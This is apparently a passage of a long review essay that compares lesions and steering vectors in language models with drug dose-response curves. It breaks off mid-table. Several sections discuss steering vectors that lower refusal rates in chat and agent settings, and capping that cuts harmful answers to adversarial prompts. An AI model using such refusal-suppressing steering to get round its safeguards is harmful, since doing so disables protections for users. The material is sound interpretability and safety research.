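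Redundancy makes the effect of a random lesion more predictable. Suppose a signal is the sum of *N* equal contributions, and a lesion removes each one with probability *s*. On average, a share 1 − *s* of the signal remains. The standard deviation of what remains, relative to that average, is

√(*s* / ((1 − *s*)*N*)).

With 1,000 contributions and a severity of 50%, the signal falls to half its size, give or take 3%. Almost every such lesion therefore has about the same effect as interpolation at *a* = 0.5. This is the simplest form of graceful degradation. With a single contribution, the signal either survives or disappears. Real contributions are unequal and can have opposite signs, so the effects of real lesions will vary more than the formula predicts.

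Whether performance collapses or declines gradually also depends on how much the rest of the network relies on the damaged part. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added noise to one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures. Accuracy collapsed at low doses when the damage was in an early layer, but declined gradually when it was in a late one. Averaged over all doses, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly with damage to the first layer and 71.9% with damage to the last of its 40 layers. Early damage has a larger effect because every later layer works with the damaged layer's output.

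The effect of model size is harder to assess. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when they lesioned a single layer. When they damaged several layers at once, a 25% lesion of the gate matrices produced repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the key matrices. They suggest that larger models need more severe damage to show symptoms. The number of layers can't be the main reason, because Qwen2.5 has 28 and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 26. Wider layers may have more redundancy. But the larger model also comes from a different family, and the test covered only 12 conditions.

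This resistance is compatible with the collapse of a 72-billion-parameter model after the loss of three neurons. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past a damaged one, so the model can often do without most of what a single layer adds. If the members of a critical set are in different layers, a lesion to one layer, however severe, leaves the members in other layers working. In Llama-3.2-1B, any one surviving member of the set of four was enough to prevent a collapse.

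### Damage also changes the kind of error

A curve of correct answers doesn't show what kinds of errors the model makes. Yang and colleagues sorted LLaVA's responses into the seven categories that clinicians use for a standard picture-naming test. They varied the share of a layer's units they damaged, from 10% to 100%, and the amount of noise. To add noise, they multiplied each affected weight by one plus a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Even the weakest noise is severe, reversing the sign of about 18% of the affected weights, so the share of units is the gentler of the two scales.

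Yang and colleagues measure overall dose as the noise level multiplied by the share of units that receive it. Accuracy fell from 96.5% at the lowest dose to 0.6% at the highest, crossing 50% at a dose of 0.73 (for example, noise of 1.46 on half of the units). The smooth curve averages over 50 random seeds and 40 layers with very different sensitivities, so it could hide abrupt failures in individual runs.

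As damage to the late layers increased, the model first replaced some correct answers with related words and then began to invent words. It called a picture of peas "corn" at a low dose in an early layer, and a tractor "sassd" at a much higher dose in a later layer. On average across layers, invented words became more common than correct answers at a dose of 1.21. The paper is inconsistent about the strongest doses. According to one passage, failures to respond dominate at those doses, but according to another, they peak at lower doses and give way to invented words.

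The location of the damage also affects the kind of errors a model makes. In the experiments by Roll and colleagues, problems with meaning and grammar were most common after lesions to early layers, while false starts and malformed words peaked after lesions about 60% of the way through the models. Two lesions with the same effect on accuracy can therefore cause quite different errors.

The lesioned models still do not closely resemble patients. Roll and colleagues applied the same scoring to 6,000 speech samples, most of them from people with aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the lesioned models' answers, while repetition appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' answers.

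Yang and colleagues report a closer match. For 97.8% of 278 patients, some run of the damaged LLaVA reproduced the patient's counts in at least six of the seven categories, within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. But they chose the best match for each patient from 200,000 runs. In a fairer comparison, they drew only five settings at random, and 35% of patients had a match that good. When they drew the count for each category independently, which removes any relationship between the kinds of error, 26% had one.

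## Steering vectors in chat and in agents: potency, efficacy and collapse

Steering is the intervention most like giving someone a drug, because it adds a signal from outside, and a researcher can keep raising the coefficient until the model's output stops making sense. Ablation removes something the network already produces, so it ends when nothing is left to remove. A steering curve can therefore plateau, or rise and then fall, at doses that have no equivalent in ordinary ablation.

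Coefficients mean little outside the experiment they come from. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the output turns to gibberish at coefficients above 0.4. One Gemma model described below shows half of the maximal effect at a coefficient of about 2,300.

### Binding and effect

In 1956, R. P. Stephenson explained why a drug's potency (the dose needed) does not determine its efficacy (the largest effect it can produce). Some of the salts he tested on guinea-pig intestine, described in the background section, never produced the full effect at any concentration. This contradicted the standard theory, in which a drug's effect was proportional to the share of receptors it occupied, so any drug that occupied all of them should produce the full effect.

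Stephenson's solution was to treat binding and effect as separate steps. A drug's affinity determines how many receptors it occupies at a given concentration, and its efficacy determines how strong a stimulus each occupied receptor produces. If *A* is the concentration, *K* the concentration that occupies half of the receptors and *e* the efficacy, the stimulus is

S = *e* × *A* / (*A* + *K*).

The response rises with S but need not be proportional to it. A simple choice is S / (1 + S), which gives the Black and Leff model from the section on name-movers, with *e* in place of τ. The largest response is then *e* / (1 + *e*) of the tissue's maximum, and the EC50 is *K* / (1 + *e*).

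A drug with *e* = 9 reaches 90% of the maximum and has an EC50 of *K*/10, while one with *e* = 99 reaches 99% and has an EC50 of *K*/100. The second curve is barely higher but lies at doses ten times lower, even though both drugs bind equally well. A change in efficacy can therefore look almost entirely like a change in potency. The same ambiguity arises when a steering vector works at a lower coefficient in one setting than in another. The vector may reach the later layers more strongly, or those layers may respond more to the same signal.

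### One vector, two settings

Researchers usually choose a steering coefficient by testing it on single chat messages. Developers may then apply it to agents, which are models that work on a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether the coefficient has the same effect in both settings. Some of the steering vectors in the study made a model decline requests more often, and others less often.

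The agent received the same request as the chat model, but inside a format for reasoning and tool use, with dummy tools that returned fixed results. Pinto used about 200 requests per case and at least five doses in each setting, plus random vectors of the same length as a control. The response was the share of requests the model declined, counting only coherent replies. Pinto fitted a four-parameter curve (starting level, final level, steepness and midpoint) to each set of responses. The midpoint is a relative EC50, the dose at which the response is halfway between the starting and final levels. The main result is the EC50 in the agent minus the EC50 in chat.

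Six of the eight combinations of model and vector passed Pinto's checks.

| Model, and the vector's effect on refusals | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Difference (95% interval) | Agent EC50 as share of chat EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (+0.78 to +1.27) | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.8) | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% |
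| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |

Gemma's difference is 72 times that of Qwen2.5-7B with more refusals, but the two shifts are almost equal as a share of the chat dose. Pinto therefore compares models by the logarithm of the ratio. Dividing each chat EC50 by the typical size of that model's residual stream reduces the spread between models from 479-fold to 22-fold, but does not produce a common unit. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem on the response axis. At similar steering strengths, the measured change in activation ranges from about 17 in a Llama model to more than 7,500 in a Gemma model, mostly because the models' activations are spread out differently.

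A coefficient chosen in chat could be badly wrong in an agent. For the Qwen2.5-7B vector that reduces refusals, a coefficient of 17 produces half the maximal effect in chat, but it is 2.8 times the coefficient needed for half the maximal effect in the agent. For Llama, the coefficient chosen in chat would be slightly too weak in the agent.

The curves' final levels agree to within 0.013, so the chat and agent settings differ mainly in potency. Pinto does not conclude that efficacy is equal. When a vector drives refusals to zero in both settings, the final levels must agree, even if one setting had more refusals to remove.

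### What could cause the shift

The two settings differ in tool format, and only the chat prompt includes an instruction that encourages compliance. Without that instruction, it should be easier to make a model refuse and harder to stop it refusing. This might explain some of the drop in EC50 for Gemma and for one of the Qwen2.5-7B vectors, but it predicts the wrong direction for Llama and for both vectors that reduce refusals.

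The size of the residual stream doesn't explain the pattern either. In the five cases Pinto checked, the stream was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent, so the same coefficient was a larger push relative to the stream. That would lower the EC50 in every model, but Llama's rose.

Poor delivery of the vector is also an unlikely explanation. In Llama, each unit of the coefficient moved the activations 19% further in the agent than in chat, yet the agent needed a higher dose. In Stephenson's terms, the step that resembles binding was stronger in the agent but the overall effect at a given dose was weaker, so the later layers must have responded less to the shift in activations. Pinto made this measurement in only three cases.

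Nobody can yet predict the shift for a new model. Pinto preregistered a prediction for Gemma, based on a measure that had ranked the earlier models perfectly. The prediction was that Gemma would need a higher dose in the agent than in chat, but it needed a lower one.

The evidence that shifts go in both directions also depends on one model. Llama has the only clear increase, and its interval includes zero (−0.03 to +1.59) if the fit leaves out the highest doses, as two of Pinto's preregistrations required. Pinto's checks also make upward shifts harder to observe, because a higher EC50 in the agent is more likely to fall in the range where the output breaks down. Finding one increase among six cases therefore doesn't reliably show how common increases are.

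### Why one gain ratio misleads

An easier way to compare settings is to divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at one dose. Pinto previously reported this gain ratio and described models as amplifying or attenuating the vector. The ratio combines differences in potency and efficacy, and how much each contributes depends on the dose.

Suppose a vector has a maximal effect of 80 percentage points in chat and an EC50 of 5. In agent A, the maximum is 85 points and the EC50 is 6. In agent B, which uses a different tool format, the maximum is 77 points and the EC50 is 4. All three dose-response curves follow the Hill equation with a coefficient of 4.

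| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in agent A | Gain, agent A | Effect in agent B | Gain, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 4.5 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 0.69 | 54.6 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 1.00 | 75.1 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 1.06 | 76.9 | 0.96 |

Agent A needs a 20% higher dose than chat to reach half of its maximal effect, and agent B needs a 20% lower dose. A researcher who tested only a dose of 10 would miss this and conclude that the vector works equally well in all three. At a dose of 5, agent A seems to attenuate the vector, and at 20 it seems to amplify it.

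At high doses, where both curves are flat, the gain approaches the ratio of the two maxima. At very low doses it approaches

(maximum in agent / maximum in chat) × (EC50 in chat / EC50 in agent)^*n*,

where *n* is the Hill coefficient. Raising to the power *n* magnifies any difference in EC50. In the example, a 20% difference in EC50 halves the gain at low doses, and with steeper curves the change would be larger still.

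If the curves differed only in EC50, they would never cross, and the gain would stay on one side of 1 at every dose. Crossing requires some other difference, such as in height or steepness. Pinto recalculated the gain for the five cases then available, which are all those in the first table except Gemma. In each, the gain is above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. It ranges from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama, and from 10.05 to 0.84 for the Qwen2.5-7B vector that increases refusals. The EC50 shifts in opposite directions in these two cases, but the gain is 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a dose of 53.

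### Steerability slopes

A slope uses several doses but has a related weakness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the steerability score that Daniel Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Braun steers Llama 2-7B-Chat at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and, at each one, averages the margin between the answer that fits the target behaviour and the one that does not. The score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the seven averages.

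If the response is a straight line, potency and efficacy can't be separated. Suppose the margin rises by 2 for each unit of the coefficient. Doubling the effect of every dose gives a slope of 4, and so does halving the dose needed for every effect. Only a bend or a plateau distinguishes the two changes. If the response bends, the average slope depends on the range of doses. In the example above, the average slope of agent A's curve is 0.69 times that of the chat curve between doses of 0 and 5, and 1.06 times between 0 and 20.

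This matters less for Braun's purpose, which is to rank 36 behaviours in one model over one range. Pinto reports that Tan and colleagues also tried other ranges and found that the overall trends hardly changed. Braun also measures the share of prompts on which steering moves the margin the wrong way. The slope doesn't show this, since a behaviour can have a positive average slope even if many prompts respond in reverse.

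Over a wide enough range of steering coefficients, the slope can have the wrong sign. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Most of the personas had negative slopes, so stronger steering produced less of the intended behaviour. The vectors worked, but their effect peaked at low to moderate coefficients, and most of the range lay beyond the peak.

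### A shift that came from incoherent output

The largest upward shift in Pinto's data was spurious. For the OLMo-2-7B vector that increases refusals, the fitted EC50 is 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent, a difference of +20.4. Reading off where the measured responses cross 0.5, without fitting a curve, gives a difference of −3.6.

The agent's response climbed to 0.995 at a dose of 30, although only 23% of its replies were coherent. At the next dose, 43, the response fell to −0.005 (negative because Pinto subtracts the unsteered refusal rate). Only two of the 200 replies at that dose were coherent, so the whole drop depends on those two. The fitting program could not calculate an uncertainty for that point, so it assigned the smallest one allowed, which gave the least reliable point the greatest weight. As a result, the best fit became a falling curve with its midpoint between 30 and 43,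 where Pinto tested no doses. In chat, no reply at 43 was coherent, so the chat curve omits that dose.

Pinto excluded this case from the main results. The data do not determine where the curve lies, so the −3.6 is not a corrected estimate either. A check based on random vectors had already flagged the case. The check requires both EC50s to be below the dose at which the real vector stops separating the two settings better than random vectors do. In three of the six accepted cases, the tested doses never reached that limit, so passing the check means less there.

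Even the accepted EC50s depend on the choice of curve. Pinto refitted the five earlier cases with five curve shapes, and the four-parameter logistic fitted best in only one case. The estimated shift varied by up to a factor of three between shapes. Its direction is much better established than its size, since it was the same for every shape in all five cases and in 59 of 60 fits that used different dose ranges. The narrow interval around Gemma's shift assumes one curve shape, so "62% of the chat dose" is a rough figure.

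### Rise, then collapse

OLMo's sudden drop is an extreme case of a common pattern. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the intended behaviour rises and then falls as the coefficient grows, while coherence and relevance to the question decline from the start towards zero. Personality traits peak lower and fade earlier than writing styles. Building the vector from more examples moves the peak to a higher coefficient, so two vectors for the same behaviour can have different usable ranges.

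Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found three patterns in a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Qwen 3.5. Yap built steering vectors for five agentic traits and tested each on 50 tasks, in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files and ask the user a question. As the strength of the vector for autonomy, or acting without asking, increased, its effect rose and then dropped sharply.

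| Coefficient | Questions to the user, per task | Other tool calls, per task | Tasks with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The curve's entire fall happens between strengths of 3 and 5, where there are no measurements, although Yap calls it a smooth inverted U. A vector for deference collapsed at a lower strength, between 2 and 3.

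At coefficients of 5 and 10, the model asks the user no questions because it no longer uses any tools. The column of questions to the user would therefore be very misleading by itself, since it falls to nearly zero at a coefficient of 2 and stays there, which looks like the plateau of a successful drug.

Yap describes the vector for eagerness to use tools as having an unstable middle range. The share of tasks with no tool call rises from 38% to 52% and 58% at coefficients of 1 and 2, then drops to 26% at 3, which Yap calls a phase transition. But the average number of tool calls other than questions rises at every step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00, so the reversal appears in only one of the two measures. The standardised effect (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) rises from 0.32 to 0.63 and then falls to 0.39, because the number of calls varied so much between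 tasks at a coefficient of 3. A few tasks with very long runs of web searches probably account for much of the average.

The vectors for persistence and risk-taking mostly suppressed behaviour. At higher coefficients, the model asked the user fewer questions but did little else instead. Yap scores a task as fully autonomous if it contains no questions to the user, so a model that does nothing gets a perfect score. By that score, both vectors had a larger standardised effect at a coefficient of 2 (1.29) than the autonomy vector (0.94). Their effects on the number of other tool calls were only about 0.25, compared with 1.00 for the autonomy vector. This weakens Yap's conclusion that all five vectors affect a single underlying tendency to act independently, though the vectors for tool use and deference did raise the number of other calls.

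A steering vector's size relative to the residual stream doesn't predict when a model will collapse. At a coefficient of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the stream's typical size, and the model still made tool calls in 74% of tasks. The deference vector was smaller, at 10.2 times, but it stopped tool calls completely, perhaps partly because it acts in an earlier layer.

A steering vector's effect also depends on when it is applied. When Yap applied the autonomy vector only while the model generated text, not while it processed the prompt, a coefficient of 2 had almost no effect on the other tool calls (0.02, compared with 1.01 when applied throughout). The nearest medical equivalent is how a patient takes a drug, since the same dose can work by injection and do nothing as a tablet.

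The two directions along one axis can also have different limits. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering from anger toward joy kept the text fluent, while steering toward anger made it incoherent. Three blinded raters agreed on the intended change in tone. A single limit on the coefficient's magnitude would be too strict for joy or too loose for anger.

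The curve for one identity could fall because another identity has replaced it, even if the model has not broken down and its text is still coherent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered three models away from their usual identity as an AI assistant. Mild steering made the models more likely to claim a human or other identity when asked to play a role. Stronger steering pushed Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B into a mystical, theatrical style.

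### Measuring the effect and the damage together

Some published curves leave out the most damaging doses. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) excludes every setting that raises perplexity by more than 50%, then reports that personality scores rise steadily with the coefficient. The exclusion is sensible for finding usable settings, but it removes the doses at which Bas and Novak found a decline, so the steady rise does not rule out a similar decline. A high baseline can also hide steering effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the unsteered model already scores near the maximum on traits such as dependability, so steering has little room to raise those scores.

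A score for overall quality is useful only if it measures what the vector damages. As Braun recounts, Nina Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that coefficients of +1 and −1 lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. Larger coefficients made its open-ended writing noticeably worse. Choosing a letter requires only one token, so a multiple-choice test can miss a loss of fluency that builds up over a long answer.

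Bas and Novak compare steering with prompting the model to play the part. Steering matched or slightly beat prompting on personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for the same model. It did much worse at imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the steering average covers all trials. If those trials include coefficients as high as 20, the average depends on how many excessive doses the experiment included.

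A fairer method is to hold the damage constant and compare the effects. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports how strongly the model expresses a trait under each steering method when coherence is exactly 80 out of 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard vector (a difference between two average activations) scores 49.8, and the best of the new methods scores 99.1. When the output has to be as coherent as it is with prompting, the scores fall to 30.2 and 76.5. Incompatible coefficients are not a problem in this comparison, because each method can use whatever dose produces the required coherence. The comparison also shows how much of the effect a user must give up for more coherent text. But a single coherence score may miss other damage, such as lost knowledge.

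Lu and colleagues measured both safety and capability under activation capping, which sets a minimum for how far each activation points toward the assistant identity. With a minimum of 5, an activation at 3 gets a push of 2, and an activation at 7 gets none. The dose is therefore larger for activations that have drifted further from the assistant identity, unlike steering that adds the same vector everywhere.

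Lu and colleagues tried four minimums, taken from the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the models' activations along this direction, over different ranges of layers. The 25th percentile offered the best compromise. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on prompts designed to draw them out, with no overall loss on four tests covering instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the setting for its results on these same tests, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. The results apply only to capping and do not show how much capability a model loses at each coefficient of a fixed steering vector.

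Even a dose that adjusts to each activation may need recalibrating in a new setting. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that minimums calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's activations in another language lie below the English minimum even when it is behaving normally, capping still raises them.

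## Why the curves look alike, and where the analogy with drugs breaks

A drug's effect levels off at high doses because a tissue has only so many receptors, or because a later step in its response reaches a limit. The network curves in the previous sections have other causes. For example, other heads make up for the ablated name-movers, and the jumps between prompts sharpen layer by layer. Steering curves level off when a behaviour can't get more frequent, and often fall once the text becomes incoherent.

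Even so, many steering curves have the same S shape as a drug's dose-response curve. The logistic function describes both, but the two fields derive it differently and use different horizontal axes.

### Binding gives an S on a logarithmic axis

Suppose drug molecules attach to identical, independent receptors and later detach. They attach at a rate proportional to the drug's concentration *C* and to the share of receptors that are free. They detach at a rate proportional to the share that are occupied. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

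*k*on × *C* × (1 − occupancy) = *k*off × occupancy.

Solving for the occupancy gives

occupancy = *C* / (*C* + *K*), where *K* = *k*off / *k*on.

*K* is the concentration that occupies half of the receptors.

The odds that a receptor is occupied, occupancy / (1 − occupancy), are *C*/*K*. The log-odds are therefore ln *C* − ln *K*, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. Any share whose log-odds follow a straight line is a logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the log-odds, so occupancy plotted on a logarithmic dose axis is S-shaped. A Hill coefficient of *n* only multiplies the line's slope by *n*, making the log-odds *n* × ln(*C*/EC50).

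Belgacem (2025), in *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions*, points out that equal ratios of dose therefore have equal effects on the log-odds. Going from 1 to 2 mg shifts the log-odds as much as going from 10 to 20 mg.

### What a Hill coefficient above 1 means

The exponent *n* would follow directly from the chemistry if *n* molecules attached to a receptor in a single step. According to *Cooperativity in Binding Processes*, that mechanism does not hold for any real system. More realistically, the first molecule to bind makes it easier for the next to do so. For a receptor with two sites, Ortega, Chamorro-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *On the Rational Design of Cooperative Receptors*, give

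*n* = 2 / (1 + √(*K*₂/*K*₁)),

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the dissociation constants for the first and second molecules. If the two are equal, *n* is 1. If the second molecule binds 81 times as tightly as the first, *n* is 1.8. It approaches 2 as the difference grows but never exceeds it.

For binding at equilibrium, the Hill coefficient gives a minimum number of binding sites. Haemoglobin's coefficient is about 2.8, so it must have at least three sites, and it has four. A low coefficient is less informative, because differences between the sites can hide cooperation between them.

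Even the minimum number of binding sites inferred from a Hill coefficient can be wrong. Stephan proves that the slope of an equilibrium system with *n* sites cannot exceed *n*/4 on a natural-logarithm axis, but also gives a one-site example that uses energy to stay out of equilibrium and reaches a slope of 0.253, above the equilibrium limit of 0.25. Ortega and colleagues describe RNA receptors that should bind only one potassium ion but have Hill coefficients well above 1. The added salt may have stabilised the folded RNA without binding to the intended site.

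Most dose-response curves also show a response rather than the fraction of binding sites occupied, so steps after binding can change the slope. Belgacem's example is the *lac* genes of *E. coli*. A repressor protein that binds to a single DNA site gives a coefficient of 1. The more than thousandfold repression in normal bacteria comes from loops in the DNA, and the often-quoted coefficient of 2 to 3 describes the response to a chemical that releases the repressor. A coefficient fitted to a network's output has even less connection to any number of binding sites.

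### Softmax gives an S on an ordinary axis

Suppose a model has to choose between "yes" and "no". Softmax turns the two logits into probabilities, and the probability of "yes" is

e^(yes logit) / (e^(yes logit) + e^(no logit)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

The margin is therefore the log-odds of "yes". If steering with coefficient *s* moves both logits linearly, the margin is *m*₀ + *gs*, where *m*₀ is the starting margin and *g* is the gain per unit of coefficient. The probability becomes

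1 / (1 + e^(−(*m*₀ + *gs*))).

This is a logistic curve in the dose itself rather than in its logarithm. Equal steps in the coefficient change the log-odds by equal amounts, and the formula also works for negative coefficients. The table compares a logistic curve (*m*₀ = −3, *g* = 1.5) with a Hill curve (EC50 = 2, *n* = 3) that has the same midpoint and the same slope there.

| Dose | Logistic | Hill |
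|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | No meaning |
| 0 | 4.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 98.5% |

A researcher with a few noisy measurements between 1 and 4 could easily mistake one curve for the other. The curves differ most clearly at zero, where the Hill curve must give a response of zero. In *Logistic Gene Regulatory Networks*, Belgacem (2026) prefers the logistic for modeling genes partly because real genes are never completely silent. Language models are similar, since softmax gives every answer some probability before any steering.

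The half-way dose is −*m*₀/*g*, so it depends on the prompt as well as the vector. A prompt with a starting margin of −6 needs twice the coefficient of one at −3, even if the vector moves the logits equally in both. In the binding model, *K* depends only on the drug and the receptor. Differences in starting margin are therefore one possible cause of EC50 shifts like those between chat and agents.

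In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether log-odds change linearly with the steering coefficient in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked Llama whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers in character. They modeled the log-odds as the sum of a starting value, a term proportional to the steering coefficient and a term that grows with the number of examples. More examples therefore lower the coefficient needed to reach a probability of 50%.

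The model's predictions for steering coefficients left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. This is good evidence for an S shape but weaker evidence for the logistic, because most smooth S-shaped curves would correlate highly with each other. Bigelow and colleagues restricted their main analysis to coefficients where the response only rises, from −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. At larger coefficients the relationship no longer held, and in one other language model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

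### From two answers to a whole vocabulary

A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering in that case, using a model simple enough for exact proofs. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context. The model has no attention, MLPs or normalisation. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, and the proofs assume it has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

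The steering vector is the usual difference between two averages. For each token, let *M* be its average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average in contexts without it. Steering multiplies the token's probability by e^(*sM*) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. *M* is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

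In a made-up example, the target concept is joy, and "joyful", "happy" and "table" have *M* values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Coefficient | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

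The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, although steering always increases it relative to that of "table". A token gains probability only while its *M* is above the average for the whole distribution, and that average rises as steering shifts probability toward tokens with a high *M*. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability peaks once, except for tokens with the highest *M*, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower coefficient than those inside it.

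The probability of the whole target concept never falls as the coefficient increases, and its curve is S-shaped. The curve is not exactly logistic, because its slope in log-odds changes as the mix of tokens changes. In the example, the slope grows from 1.1 at zero toward 2 at large coefficients. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest *M*, its probability approaches zero at large positive and negative coefficients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof gives this limit, although they describe the probability as returning to its unsteered value.

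The same paper covers the damage to the model's general predictions. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is its exponential. Near zero, steering raises cross-entropy by about

½ × *V* × *s*²,

where *V* is the variance of *M* across likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to *s* because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest cross-entropy, and the curve is flat at its lowest point.

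The intended effect, in contrast, is roughly proportional to the dose at low doses. In the example, a coefficient of 0.1 raises the share of joy words by 1.0 percentage point and cross-entropy by 0.0006. Doubling the coefficient roughly doubles the gain, to 2.2 points, but quadruples the damage, to 0.0025. This is a theoretical reason to expect a therapeutic window at low coefficients. It also suggests that general damage has no true onset, so the off-target onset that Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting would depend on the smallest rise researchers can detect. On a narrower task, where the model is not already at its best, small doses of steering could also improve performance.

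### Normalisation sets a second limit

In the simplified model, increasing the coefficient eventually puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest *M*. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises the residual stream. Later layers receive a normalised input, so their total contribution stays bounded however large the coefficient is. As the coefficient grows, the steering vector becomes much larger than everything else in the stream, and the final normalisation removes its length and leaves only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach fixed values that no longer depend on the prompt, one set for large positive coefficients and another for large negative ones.

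To see how this levelling-off works, suppose the stream has a length of 10, the steering vector has a length of 1 and points at right angles to it, and later layers add nothing. With a steering coefficient of *s*, the steered stream's component along the steering vector is *s* / √(*s*² + 100) of its total length. This share is 45% when *s* is 5, 71% at 10, 89% at 20 and 99.5% at 100. Its square is *s*² / (*s*² + 10²), which is exactly a Hill curve with an EC50 of 10 and *n* = 2. The Hill coefficient of 2 comes from Pythagoras's theorem, as the example involves no binding.

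### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 transformers, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered the models toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared across models and concepts. The plotted tokens were chosen because they were the most likely at a coefficient of 200, which favours tokens that rise but does not force them to fall again. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate at large coefficients. When steering was applied at a middle layer, these were generally not the tokens with the highest *M*.

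Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero in every model and levelled off at large coefficients, as predicted.

The concept curve had the weakest support. At each coefficient, the models generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the S shape "more often true than false" in their additional tests. The shape was less clear for difficult concepts such as lying, and steering in early layers gave erratic curves. For one small Gemma model steered toward evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came mostly from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it.

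The original judging prompt also accepted any word related to the concept, even in text that made no sense. This may explain why these curves tend to stay high at large coefficients, whereas Bas and Novak found that steered personality traits rise and then fade as the coefficient grows. A model that repeats "happiness" endlessly would satisfy the original prompt but fail a test that requires a coherent display of the trait.

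### Fitting a Hill curve to a dose that stops at 1

Interpolation strength normally runs from 0 to 1, which makes the Hill equation hard to fit. With an EC50 of 0.5 and *n* = 2, the effect at full ablation is 1 / (1 + 0.5²), or 80% of Emax. The remaining 20% lies at strengths beyond full ablation, so estimating Emax requires extrapolation, and any error in Emax carries over to the EC50.

The table compares that curve with one that has quite different parameters.

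| Ablation strength | Loss if Emax = 100, EC50 = 0.5, n = 2 | Loss if Emax = 130, EC50 = 0.7, n = 1.5 |
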